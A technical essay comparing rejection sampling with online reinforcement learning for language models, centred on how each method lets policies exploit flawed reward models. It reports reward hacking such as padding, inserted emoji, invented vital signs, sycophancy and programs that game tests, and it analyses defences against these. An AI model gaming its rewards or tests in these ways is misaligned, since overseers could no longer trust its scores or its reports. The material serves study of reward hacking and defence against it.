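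*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that if the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 10,000 points to an answer that the language model writes once in a billion tries. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average reward but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.013 nats, so an ordinary KL penalty would hardly discourage it. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, optimising with a KL penalty does improve true utility.

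With best-of-32, the probability of selecting the 10,000-point answer would be at most 32 in a billion. This is partly because best-of-n limits how much any answer's probability can increase, and partly because it uses only the order of the scores.

### Rank instead of size

Suppose a reward model scores three sensible answers to a prompt at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and a nonsensical fourth at 40. RAFT trains on the nonsense with a weight of 1, exactly as it would if the score were 1.3. REINFORCE would weight it by its score, so the weight would be 40 instead of 1.3. ReST also caps the influence of a high score, since every answer that clears the threshold counts the same.

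Some evidence suggests that the order of a reward model's scores is more reliable than their size. Dong and colleagues checked their reward model's predictions against human choices and found it overconfident. When it gave one answer a high probability of beating another, it was right less often than it predicted. They suggested that RAFT would also be less sensitive to noisy rewards, and when they added random noise to the scores, RAFT's training changed little while PPO's slowed down. However, a policy can learn to exploit a consistent preference for padding, unlike noise that is redrawn each time, and ranking doesn't prevent this if the padded answer comes first.

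Ranking can amplify a small flaw in the reward model. If four answers are equally good and the reward model gives a tiny bonus for length, RAFT picks the longest every time and trains on it at full weight. An update based on the size of the reward would treat the four answers almost alike.

Protection against absurd scores does not require fixed samples either. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, so the nonsense answer in the example above has a weight of 1.73, compared with 1.17 if its score had been 1.3. The same division inflates tiny differences, as ranking does. PPO implementations often clip or normalise rewards, and Dong and colleagues themselves describe this as critical to PPO's success.

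BOND goes further and uses rank alone, although it is an online method. Its reward is essentially the logarithm of an answer's percentile, so moving an answer from the 10th percentile to the 20th adds 0.69, while moving it from the 90th to the top adds only 0.11. The policy therefore gains more from avoiding bad answers than from reaching the highest scores. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both this feature and the use of ranks make the reward harder to hack. If they are right, online training can have the same benefit.

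### Reading the data before training on it

Rejection sampling produces a file of selected answers before the model trains on them. Gulcehre and colleagues list this as an advantage of ReST because developers can check the data for signs of reward hacking between the Grow and Improve steps.

In an early version of Dong and colleagues' experiments, the reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to answers containing emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon began inserting them at random. The researchers noticed that the diversity of the selected answers was falling quickly. They then cleaned or deleted the affected answers, without having to change the reward model. The example supports the argument, but the inspection didn't prevent the damage the first time, because the model's output had already collapsed when they found the cause.

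A round of RAFT selects 2,048 answers of up to 128 tokens each, which one person could read in about 13 hours. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of an exploit that affects 1% of the data, but only a 26% chance if the exploit affects 0.1%. Nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of ReST's 890 million Chinese–English candidates, so the developer would have to rely on samples and automatic checks. The reader also has to recognise an example as an exploit, which is much easier with stray emoji than with a plausible false claim.

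The file of selected samples is easy to interpret because the model will learn to imitate everything in it. In GRPO, the same answer can become more or less likely depending on the other answers in its group, so a reader would need each answer's training weight as well as its text. Online runs also produce logs, but each batch has normally changed the model before anyone reads them. A developer could review every batch before training on it, but would need large, infrequent batches to keep the work manageable, which amounts to working in rounds. Fixing the data in advance therefore lets developers inspect it before training, though they still have to do the inspection.

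SuperHF uses the same supervised loss as RAFT, but it leaves little time to read anything between updates, because it takes one training step on the selected answers and then samples again from the updated model. When Mukobi and colleagues collected answers to more prompts before each update, up to a single pass over the whole set, the average training score tended to fall.

### Stopping, testing and retraining between rounds

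The policy stops changing at the end of each round, so the developer can test it, ask people to judge its answers and decide whether to continue. Gulcehre and colleagues propose using this pause to update the reward model on human judgements of the latest policy's answers, but they leave this for future work.

Suppose a round of fine-tuning has taught the policy to end its answers with a confident but empty summary. The original comparisons may include few such endings, so the reward model has little data for judging them. Annotators can compare answers with and without these summaries, and the retrained reward model can score the summaries lower before the next selection. If the policy kept training during the weeks this took, the new comparisons would cover answers it no longer wrote.

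An online run can also pause while the developer collects comparisons and retrains the reward model. It allows finer control over early stopping, because the developer can save a checkpoint every few updates. If the model reproduced best-of-32 exactly, successive rounds of rejection sampling would be 2.50 nats apart, and the point of highest true reward might lie between them. The fourth argument is therefore about working habits. Rejection sampling has to halt between rounds, which makes a review likely, whereas somebody has to schedule one in an online run.

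A pause also helps only if the developer checks something other than the proxy reward. Dong and colleagues recommend stopping early because, in both RAFT and PPO, the gold reward tended to fall once the proxy reward had levelled off or begun to grow more slowly. Yet their own rule was to end a run after the proxy reward had stayed level for three rounds, by which time the best model could be several rounds old.

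### Original data in the mix

The last argument is that keeping original data in the training set, as ReST does with human translations, limits how far the model can move. Suppose a share λ of the data is selected samples, the rest is original, and the model learns the mixture exactly. Then a fault absent from the original data can appear in at most a share λ of the model's answers, and the divergence from the original distribution is at most λ times what it would be with selected samples alone. For a round of best-of-32, 20% original data lowers the maximum divergence from 2.50 nats to 2.00, while 1% lowers it only to 2.47.

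SuperHF has no original data in its mix but achieves something similar through its loss,

L(π) = KL(s ‖ π) + β KL(π₀ ‖ π),

where s is the distribution of selected answers and π₀ is the starting model. If the policy could match any distribution, the minimum would be (s + βπ₀) / (1 + β), a mixture of the two. At β = 0.35, a value that Mukobi and colleagues used, the starting model makes up 26% of it.

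Their experiments suggest that selection needs this kind of penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with and without it and measured how similar the model's answers to different questions were. Without the penalty, the reward was highest but the answers became nearly identical. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the conversation violated community standards. It gave this reply or a close variant to almost every question written to provoke harmful answers, and to some innocent ones. With β at 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the answers stayed about as varied as the original model's.

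PPO's standard KL penalty also anchors the policy to the starting model, but it measures divergence in the opposite direction from SuperHF's. PPO uses KL(π ‖ π₀), which mainly penalizes the policy for producing answers that the starting model would hardly ever produce. SuperHF uses KL(π₀ ‖ π), which mainly penalizes the policy for losing answers that the starting model did produce. Suppose training takes an answer from one in a million to half of all answers and leaves the rest in their old proportions. The change measures 6.2 nats under PPO's penalty and only 0.69 under SuperHF's. PPO's penalty is therefore the stronger guard against a new exploit, while SuperHF's does more to preserve variety. SuperHF's weaker guard matters little in a single round, because best-of-32 will almost never select an answer that the starting model produces once in a million tries.

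## The case that repeated selection ends in the same exploitation

The guarantees for selection cover a single round, but developers usually run several. Critics of the idea that selection is safer argue that exploitation depends on how flawed the reward is and how much optimisation the developer applies in total. They think the choice of algorithm mainly affects how soon the flaws appear.

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) argues that even best-of-n sampling is prone to reward hacking, because it "trusts the reward model too much without any regularization". Meta's Llama 2 developers, who used both rejection sampling and PPO, considered the difference between the two methods less pronounced in their own work because they trained in repeated rounds.

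### How the rounds compound

On a scale that ranks the original model's answers from 0 to 1, the best of n answers falls below rank u with probability uⁿ. If fine-tuning reproduces the selected distribution exactly, a single answer from the new model also falls below u with probability uⁿ. The second round draws n of these answers, and all of them fall below u with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u^(n²). After T rounds the probability is u^(n^T), exactly as if the developer had drawn n^T answers from the original model and kept the best one. Putting n^T in place of n in the single-round formula gives the divergence from the original model:

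KL = T log n − 1 + n^(−T).

For n = 32, the policy is 2.5 nats from the original model after one round, 5.9 after two and 9.4 after three. Each round moves the policy only 2.5 nats from the model that generated its samples, but the second and third rounds add about 3.4 and 3.5 nats to the distance from the original. The maximum factor by which any one answer's probability can increase also compounds, from 32 after one round to 32,768 after three.

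Sessa and colleagues observed this kind of compounding in their experiments with BOND. When they trained models towards a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target, the proxy reward levelled off, soonest for the smallest n. When they used n = 2 or n = 4 but moved the anchor model every 1,000 steps, the proxy reward kept rising. Both approaches reached about the same reward at a given KL divergence, so repeating the selection moved the policy further along the same reward-KL curve. The experiments measured the proxy reward, so they do not show when the true reward began to fall.

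This compounding is also why developers repeat the rounds. As *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains, one round of distillation can at best make a model as good as best-of-n sampling from the starting model, and further gains require selecting again from the improved model. The extra rounds amplify any exploit that the reward model scores highly, just as they amplify good answers.

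When a model trains repeatedly on a single pool, the final threshold limits the divergence however many passes the model makes, so the effect does not compound in this way. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit that outscores everything else. If the developer keeps the top 10% of a single pool, the exploit's share of the kept answers stops at 1%. If each round keeps the top 10% of a fresh pool, the exploit's share reaches 1% after the first round, 10% after the second and 100% after the third. For a method like ReST, which filters each pool several times, the number of pools therefore matters more than the number of training passes.

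### An exploit in one answer in 1,000

The same exploit spreads even faster with best-of-n, which selects it whenever it appears among the n answers to a prompt. If each round of fine-tuning exactly reproduces the distribution of selected answers, the exploit's share grows from 0.1% to 1 − 0.999^(n^T) after T rounds.

| Round | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
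| 2 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 40% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 23% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 64% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A rarer exploit takes only a little longer to spread, because each round multiplies a small share by about n. At n = 32, an exploit that starts in one answer in a million reaches 3.2% of answers after three rounds and 65% after four.

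Online training with a KL penalty can exploit the flaw less than repeated selection does. A perfect PPO run ends at a policy proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). If all other answers score the same and the exploit scores one point more, the exploit's final share is 0.7% at β = 0.5, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. Two exact rounds of best-of-32 would exploit the flaw more than PPO at β = 0.2 but less than PPO at β = 0.1.

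If the exploit scored only 0.01 points more than the other answers, PPO at β = 0.1 would barely change its share of answers. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer however small its lead, so it would spread the exploit just as fast as it would with a larger lead. Over several rounds, even a trivial flaw in the reward model can lead to an exploit that appears in nearly every answer.

### What slows the spread

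The table covers only exploits that beat every other answer, but many real flaws give a smaller advantage. Suppose n = 2 and an answer with the exploit beats an ordinary one only 60% of the time. While the exploit is rare, its share grows by about 20% a round, whereas the share of an exploit that always wins doubles. The weaker exploit therefore takes 13 rounds to grow from 0.1% to 1%, instead of four.

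The table also assumes that the reward model stays the same, but Meta's developers scored each round of Llama 2 answers with their best reward model at the time. They also compared their scores with those of a more general reward model, trained on varied public data, and had not seen the two diverge. They suspected that the repeated model updates might be helping to prevent divergence. In later rounds they also reused the best samples from all earlier rounds, because a version trained only on the previous round's samples had lost some abilities, such as writing rhyming lines. Older samples come from policies closer to the original, so including them weakens the compounding.

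The least realistic assumption is that fine-tuning copies the selected answers perfectly. In Dong and colleagues' RAFT run with n = 32, the average proxy reward rose from 0.77 to 2.29, while the starting model's best-of-32 answers averaged 3.43. By this rough comparison, all the rounds together gave little more than half the improvement of a single round with perfect copying. Ten such perfect rounds would have moved the policy about 34 nats from the starting model.

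Suppose each round moves the policy only a tenth of the way towards the selected distribution. With n = 32, the exploit's share rises from 0.1% to 0.4% after one round and 1.6% after two, and it passes 50% in the tenth. The small steps delay the exploit substantially, but it still takes over eventually because each selection contains more of it than the current policy does. Average reward may also be a poor guide to how fast the exploit spreads, because a model can learn a stock phrase from a few hundred examples, much faster than it learns to write better answers in general.

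Adding original data to every round caps the exploit's share, but critics can reply that this protection comes from regularisation rather than selection, and that a KL penalty gives similar protection in an online run.

### How many answers each method searches

Neither method can reinforce an answer it never samples, so the number of samples affects which flaws a run can find. RAFT with n = 32 drew 65,536 answers a round, or roughly 655,000 to 786,000 over 10 to 12 rounds. The PPO stage of Llama 2 used batches of 512 answers for 200 to 400 steps, or 102,400 to 204,800 answers in total. The RAFT runs drew about three to eight times as many answers. The models and rewards differed, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale.

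An exploit that appears once in 100,000 answers has a 48% chance of turning up in RAFT's first round, but only a 0.5% chance in the first PPO batch. If it turns up and outscores the other candidates, RAFT trains on it at full weight.

PPO changes the policy before almost every batch, so hundreds of small steps can lead to answers that the original model would almost never write. RAFT can follow the same path, but it gets only about ten chances to sample from a changed model. Rejection sampling therefore tends to find rare flaws that already exist in the original model's answers, while online training is better at reaching flaws that are many small steps away. A low KL divergence early in a run is weak evidence that either method has missed the flaws it is good at finding.

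### Selecting less strictly

If the score causes the problem, a developer can either rely on it less or repair it. Liu and colleagues rely on it less by using statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO).

For each prompt, the starting model writes 64 answers. RSO accepts an answer with the classical rejection-sampling probability, exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the answer's score and r_max is the highest score among the answers not yet accepted, and it continues until it has accepted eight. With β = 0.5, the value used in the paper, an answer half a point below r_max has a 37% chance of acceptance, and an answer two points below has a 1.8% chance. A ranking model then compares the accepted answers in pairs, and RSO trains the policy to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

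Ordinary best-of-n is the limit as β approaches zero, where only the highest-scoring answers are kept. A very large β accepts every answer. Liu and colleagues treat β as a measure of how much the developer trusts the reward model, and recommend a larger value when the model is less accurate. Their reward model agreed with human choices on 73% of held-out comparisons for summaries and 70% for dialogue.

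This test of RSO used a model with 770 million parameters. The table shows how often two reward models scored its answers above reference answers. The proxy model guided the training, while the gold model was a different language model trained on the same human comparisons. The middle row uses the same loss as RSO but takes its pairs from the starting model without selecting by score.

| Method | Summaries: proxy, gold | Dialogue: proxy, gold |
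|---|---|---|
| RAFT, one round | 74.8%, 68.5% | 58.2%, 40.0% |
| Pairs without selection | 88.6%, 78.1% | 85.1%, 58.7% |
| RSO | 92.4%, 82.2% | 86.9%, 59.2% |

RSO had the highest gold win rates, and human raters chose its answers most often. But the gap between proxy and gold win rates was larger for RSO than for RAFT on both tasks. Most of RSO's advantage over RAFT seems to come from training on pairs, since the method in the middle row already achieves most of the gain. Compared with that method, RSO narrowed the gap slightly on summaries and widened it slightly on dialogue. The results therefore show that RSO is a better training method, but not that it clearly reduces reward hacking.

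Liu and colleagues also tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 gave the highest proxy win rate. Reward hacking would raise that rate, so the low score at β = 0 must have some other cause, such as a lack of variety in the training pairs.

Repeating RSO would also weaken its protection. One exact round multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so T rounds multiply it by a factor proportional to exp(Tr/β). Five such rounds at β = 0.5 would have the same effect as one at β = 0.1. To avoid this, the developer would have to regularise every round towards the original model instead of the latest one. Liu and colleagues ran only one round, although they mention that RSO could use several.

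### Making the reward model pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, repair the score by training the reward model against best-of-n sampling. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps. A base policy writes 64 answers to each prompt, the current reward model picks its favourite, and an update lowers the score of that answer relative to a reference answer. The update also has to keep the reward model's predictions consistent with the original human comparisons. The reward model r therefore minimises

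(average r of best-of-64 answers) − (average r of reference answers) + b × (loss on human comparisons),

where b is a weight.

Suppose the ordinary reward model overrates summaries that end with a confident prediction. PET can lower their scores without much increasing the loss on the human comparisons, unless those comparisons show that people clearly prefer such endings. High scores therefore remain only where the comparisons support them. Best-of-64 sampling is a convenient opponent because it finds high-scoring answers without training a second policy each time the reward model changes.

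Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries, using models with 1 billion parameters and a larger language model as the judge. The judge preferred the starting model's summaries to human ones 25.6% of the time. Best-of-n sampling with the ordinary reward model raised this to 28.4% for n = 16 and 34.2% for n = 128. With the pessimistic reward model, it was 38.2% for n = 16 and 36.8% for n = 128.

Training the policy with PPO and no KL penalty made the difference much larger. With the ordinary reward, the win rate fell to 7.2% and the policy ended 193 nats from the reference model. With the pessimistic reward, the win rate reached 40.8%, even though the policy had moved 114 nats. This is good evidence that a large KL divergence is harmful only if the score is inaccurate for the answers the policy reaches. But PPO with the ordinary reward and an ordinary KL penalty scored 40.2%, so on this task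 the pessimistic reward removed the need for a penalty without producing clearly better summaries. The gain was clearer on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where PPO scored 98.3% with the pessimistic reward and no penalty, compared with 91.8% with the ordinary reward and penalty.

Xu and colleagues' results also somewhat support the idea that selection is safer. Best-of-128 improved the summaries, whereas PPO with the same reward model and no penalty ruined them. But one round of best-of-128 moves the policy at most 3.9 nats, so the two runs differ enormously in total optimisation as well as in algorithm. To separate the two effects, someone would have to repeat the selection until the policy had moved about as far as it did under PPO.

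### Choosing which answers people label

A developer can also ask experts to label some answers and use those labels to correct the score, but rare exploits seldom appear among ordinary answers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling as a better way to choose which answers the experts see. The score in the paper comes from a judge, a language model that rates answers.

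Every reward function within a certain distance of the judge's score has a policy that perfect training on it would produce. The envelope is the distribution that gives each answer the highest probability any of these policies gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. An answer that would be common after training on some plausible reward therefore has a good chance of reaching the experts, even if the original model almost never writes it.

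Counting the KL penalty as part of the objective, the final policy is worse than one trained on the true reward by at most CV/(2β). V is the variance of the corrected score's remaining errors on the distribution that the experts' answers came from. C is the largest factor by which any of the possible policies could make an answer more likely than that distribution does. The envelope gives the lowest possible worst-case value of C. The proof assumes that the true reward and the corrected score both lie within the chosen distance of the judge, which a developer usually cannot verify.

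The developer first trains a model against the uncorrected judge, and this model produces many of the answers that the judge overrates. The developer then samples answers from it and uses rejection sampling to select answers for experts to label, rather than for the model to imitate. The selection favors answers to which the model assigns low probability. After experts label the selected answers, the developer corrects the judge and restarts training from the original model.

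Dandapanthula and colleagues tried this on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, including ones with invented vital signs. They corrected the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained the note-writing model with DPO. Before training, 1.6% of its notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training, this rose to 19.8% when the labelled notes came from the original model and fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. Average quality started at 0.651 on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell to 0.563 in the first case and rose to 0.658 in the second. The labels and quality ratings came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so the experiment does not show that physicians would have agreed with them.

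A second experiment used trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against that judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on the original model's answers, but fell to 2.1% with 256 labels from the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues allowed only two answers to each question and calculated the optimised policy exactly. This separates the effect of the labels from the effects of PPO or rejection sampling, but makes the task much simpler than real training.

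In both experiments, labelling answers directly from the model trained against the uncorrected judge also worked. The envelope's extra weighting matters when the judge overrates several kinds of answer by different amounts, because the trained model mostly produces the most overrated kind, leaving few examples of the others to label. The weighting also helps when the judge underrates good, ordinary answers, which the trained model no longer produces.

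### Time to notice the exploit

Supporters of selection from fixed samples can accept that exploitation compounds over repeated rounds and still argue that its slower growth gives developers time to notice it. Developers can review answers after each round, which is a cruder version of labelling the output of a model trained against the flawed judge. The exploit is easier to find in these answers because selection has made it more common.

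A reader who checks 300 random answers before training will probably miss an exploit that appears in one answer in 1,000. After one exact round with n = 32, the exploit appears in 3.2% of answers, and the same check has a more than 99.9% chance of finding it. The next round would raise its share to 64%, so the exploit is easy to find but still uncommon at only one pause between rounds.

With n = 4, the same reader has a 70% chance of seeing the exploit after the first round and a 99% chance after the second, when it affects 1.6% of answers. The exploit doesn't affect a majority of answers until the fifth round, so the reader gets four reviews before then instead of one. Imperfect fine-tuning adds more reviews. A developer who wants this protection should therefore use several mild rounds rather than a few strict ones, and read the answers after each.

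## The case that online optimisation is worth its added risk

Mild rounds of fine-tuning with a review after each make exploits easier to catch, but the model then trains mostly on answers from an earlier version of itself. Defenders of online training argue that this sacrifices too much ability. They accept that continual updates give the policy more chances to exploit a flaw in the reward, but think developers can contain the risk in other ways.

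DPO began as a method for fixed datasets, but Xiong and colleagues list several papers from 2023 and 2024 in which it worked much better once intermediate versions of the model wrote new answers to compare. Lanchantin and colleagues later got most of that improvement by refreshing the answers only occasionally. Rejection sampling can refresh its answers too, so the case for online training depends on how often the answers need refreshing and on what else online training provides.

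### Wrong answers and fresh samples

Rejection sampling discards bad answers, while online algorithms also learn from them. If a coding agent, a model that works on software by issuing commands, sometimes repeats one command until it reaches its length limit, those runs fail and rejection sampling drops them. The looping then becomes rarer only as successful behaviour replaces it, whereas online training directly makes it less likely. Some developers discard overlong runs from online training as well, to reduce noise in the reward. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, warn against this because many of their overlong runs were loops, and an agent that is never penalised for looping may do it more often.

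Wrong answers are most useful for training when the model has also answered the same prompt correctly. Xiong and colleagues tested this with REINFORCE, giving correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, the update makes all of them less likely but gives the model no correct answer to learn from. Dropping those prompts improved training significantly, while dropping prompts with only correct answers did little. GRPO already ignores both kinds of prompt, which explains most of its advantage over plain REINFORCE. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this hardly mattered. The type of mistake may matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

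Fresh samples help because a model's abilities change during training. If the model solves a problem once in 100 tries, a group of eight answers has an 8% chance of including a correct one. If training on other problems raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57%. An online run can use the problem from then on, whereas rejection sampling has to wait for the next round of sampling.

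Both mechanisms depend on the score being right. If one of four sampled programs passes by gaming the tests and the other three are honest attempts that fail, GRPO reinforces the exploit and makes the honest attempts less likely.

### Rejection sampling run almost online

Xiong and colleagues compared the algorithms on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, RAFT and GRPO sampled four answers to each of 1,024 prompts. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

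| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on the first model and 0.8 on the second. The importance weights and clipping that turn RAFT into RAFT++ made a bigger difference of 3.8 and 1.7 points. PPO and REINFORCE both learn from wrong answers, yet they scored lower than RAFT++ on both models.

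RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed noticeably around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. By then the RAFT++ policy's entropy had fallen low, so it was trying fewer kinds of solution. Xiong and colleagues think that negative examples keep a policy exploring for longer. However, raising the upper clipping limit slowed the fall in entropy and improved RAFT++ late in training on the LLaMA model. Developers can therefore preserve some variety without training on wrong answers.

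Because RAFT also ran almost online, this comparison mainly tests whether training on negative examples helps, rather than whether online training beats offline training. It found a small benefit from negative examples. The comparison used a program to check final answers and did not measure exploitation, so it doesn't show whether GRPO's extra accuracy came with more reward hacking.

### One round against 300 updates

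*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares GRPO with rejection sampling that really was offline. The task was to apply several steps to a range of integers, such as keeping the even numbers, squaring them and adding them up. Each problem has one correct answer, which a program can check. Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 100 problems of mixed difficulty. For rejection sampling, the model generated 192 answers to each problem before training, then trained on the correct ones. GRPO spread the same total of 19,200 answers over 300 updates, with no KL penalty.

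On 300 new problems, the starting model scored 67.3%, the rejection-sampling model 69.6% and the GRPO model 78.8%. Most of GRPO's gain came from the hardest third of the problems, where it scored 58.0% and the starting model 29.0%. No single-round rejection-sampling model scored above 29.7% on those problems, even though Chaudhry tried nine training configurations for each of them and only one for GRPO.

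The rejection-sampling recipe, however, kept every correct answer, so most of the training data came from problems that the model could already solve easily. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 prompts but supplied only 7.5% of the selected answers. Capping the number of answers per problem, as ReST-EM does, might have narrowed the gap.

Chaudhry then repeated the selection on 73 problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. One round gave 66.9%, three rounds 70.1% and GRPO 77.8%, so the extra rounds recovered about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. That share is rough, because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining gap could come from GRPO's negative examples, its hundreds of refreshes instead of three, its higher learning rate or its larger number of samples, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

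The two experiments suggest that sampling fresh answers matters more than training on wrong ones. When RAFT++ sampled again after every few updates, it came within a point of GRPO without using any negative examples. With only one round, rejection sampling fell 8 to 11 points behind. This reading is tentative because the tasks and the number of prompts also differed. If it is right, the benefit of online training comes largely from frequent resampling, which worries critics because it also lets a policy keep exploiting a flaw in the reward.

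However, GRPO did not enable the model to solve problems that the starting model could not. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. The starting model's samples therefore already contained correct answers for selection to use on nearly every problem. The difficulty was producing correct answers reliably, which GRPO improved.

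Two control runs used the same online recipe with bad rewards. When Chaudhry assigned rewards at random, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. Random rewards favour no answer on average, so the damage presumably came from the accumulated noise of 300 updates. When the reward only checked that the model stated a final answer, the share of sampled answers with an explicit answer line rose from 77% to 99%. Accuracy on the model's most likely answer fell to 63.7%, although average accuracy on random samples rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. Each control was a single run, and Chaudhry did not test rejection sampling with the same bad rewards, so it is unclear whether it would have done less harm.

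### Larger gains on coding tasks

The gap between rejection sampling and online training was wider when Golubev and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. They ran the original model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and trained it for one pass on the 6,548 runs that passed the tests. They then trained it online with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, rose from 11.4% to 20.5% after rejection sampling and to 39.0% after online training. The final agent solved more issues in one attempt than the original model solved in ten attempts, which was 31.0%.

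Those figures overstate the advantage of the online method, because the online stage ran for more than 100 iterations after a single round of selection. Golubev and colleagues did not test further rounds of selection. Success rates also rose on tasks outside the training set, from 22.5% to 35.0% on one monthly set and from 21.0% to 31.7% on another. Automated tests judged those tasks too, so a general trick for passing tests would have counted as success.

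Many comparisons in this field vary the teacher along with the algorithm. *CodeScout* (2026) describes rejection sampling for coding agents as training a smaller model on the successful runs of a stronger, often proprietary, model. Golubev and colleagues list one such agent at 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, close to their own result. Supervised training can therefore reach similar scores when there is a better model to copy. But copying loses the main protection of selecting from a model's own runs, because the stronger model may write exploits that the smaller one would never have produced.

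Not every form of reinforcement learning outperforms rejection sampling. In *SWE-Dev* (2025), OREO, a more complex reinforcement-learning method that trains on a fixed dataset without fresh samples, showed no clear advantage. It solved 17.0% of software tasks with 1,800 training runs, while rejection sampling solved 18.0% with 2,000.

Other researchers combine the two approaches, partly because GRPO wastes more of its samples as a run progresses. In Chaudhry's runs on mixed problems, the share of groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong rose from under 30% in the first 25 steps to more than 60% in the last 25. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) uses filtering to find better starting points. The model writes several programs for each task, and the developer drops tasks on which the rewards hardly vary. The method then cuts the best program short at the end of a line, usually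 an early one, and GRPO trains on new continuations from there. The paper reports better results on code benchmarks than with GRPO or DAPO alone. The model isn't trained to copy the opening lines, but if they come from a program that games the tests, GRPO will start from a point where the exploit is easy to find again.

### Whether online training stays closer to the original model

Defenders of online training can also argue that it moves a model less far from its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO with supervised training on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. At the same level of skill on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised models lost many of theirs. A model's divergence from the original,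 measured on the new task, predicted how much it had forgotten, and the GRPO models diverged less.

However, the supervised models in that comparison trained on answers from outside sources. On the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a method that sampled from the current model and trained only on its correct answers, which is rejection sampling with constantly refreshed samples. It stayed about as close to the starting model as GRPO did and forgot about as little. A method that learned from wrong answers but used a fixed set of outside data behaved like ordinary supervised training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the difference to training on the model's own answers, and suggests that new samples at the start of each epoch might be enough. The result therefore favours rejection sampling on a model's own answers as much as it favours GRPO. In Xiong and colleagues'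 runs, RAFT++ moved away from the starting model faster than GRPO early in training, but it also improved faster.

Staying close to the original model also doesn't prevent a policy from gaming its reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that online training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the policy that diverges least from the original among those that always earn the reward. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly 5% of the time, passes by gaming the tests 15% of the time and otherwise fails. The closest policy that always passes keeps the same ratio of honest to gamed passes, so it games the tests in 75% of its answers. It diverges from the original by 1.6 nats, while a policy that always solves the task honestly diverges by at least 3.0 nats.

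### Keeping online training under control

The claim that developers can manage the added risk rests mostly on four controls, of which the KL penalty has the clearest support. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with a small model, PPO on an ordinary reward ruined the summaries without the penalty and improved them with it. Researchers who use checkable rewards often leave the penalty out, as Chaudhry and Shenfeld and colleagues did.

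Early stopping needs a measure of quality that the reward doesn't influence. When a software upgrade changed how Golubev and colleagues' agent sampled its answers, evaluation scores improved at first, then fell after 5 to 10 training iterations. They recovered once the team restored the old sampling. A developer who had looked only at the first results would have kept the change. Frequent checks create a smaller problem, which is that chance differences between checkpoints can look like real ones. If a run saves 30 equally good checkpoints and people compare 300 answers from each with a reference answer, luck alone will make the highest-scoring checkpoint appear about six percentage points better than it is.

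Reward shaping changes the score before the policy trains on it. One common approach flattens the top of the scale, for instance by applying the sigmoid function σ to an answer's lead over a reference answer. A lead of three points then gives a reward of 0.95 and a lead of ten gives almost 1, so increasing an already large lead adds little reward. Other forms target a particular behaviour. Golubev and colleagues subtracted a penalty that started at a set number of turns and grew to a full point at the maximum, so a successful run that used every turn received no reward.

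With a reward ensemble, the developer trains several reward models and lowers an answer's combined score when the individual scores differ. Suppose four models give a sensible answer scores close to 1.0, and give a strange one 5.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The strange answer has the higher average, but the sensible one wins if the developer uses the lowest score. This helps with errors peculiar to one model, but if all four were trained on the judgements of people who preferred long answers, they will all score padding highly.

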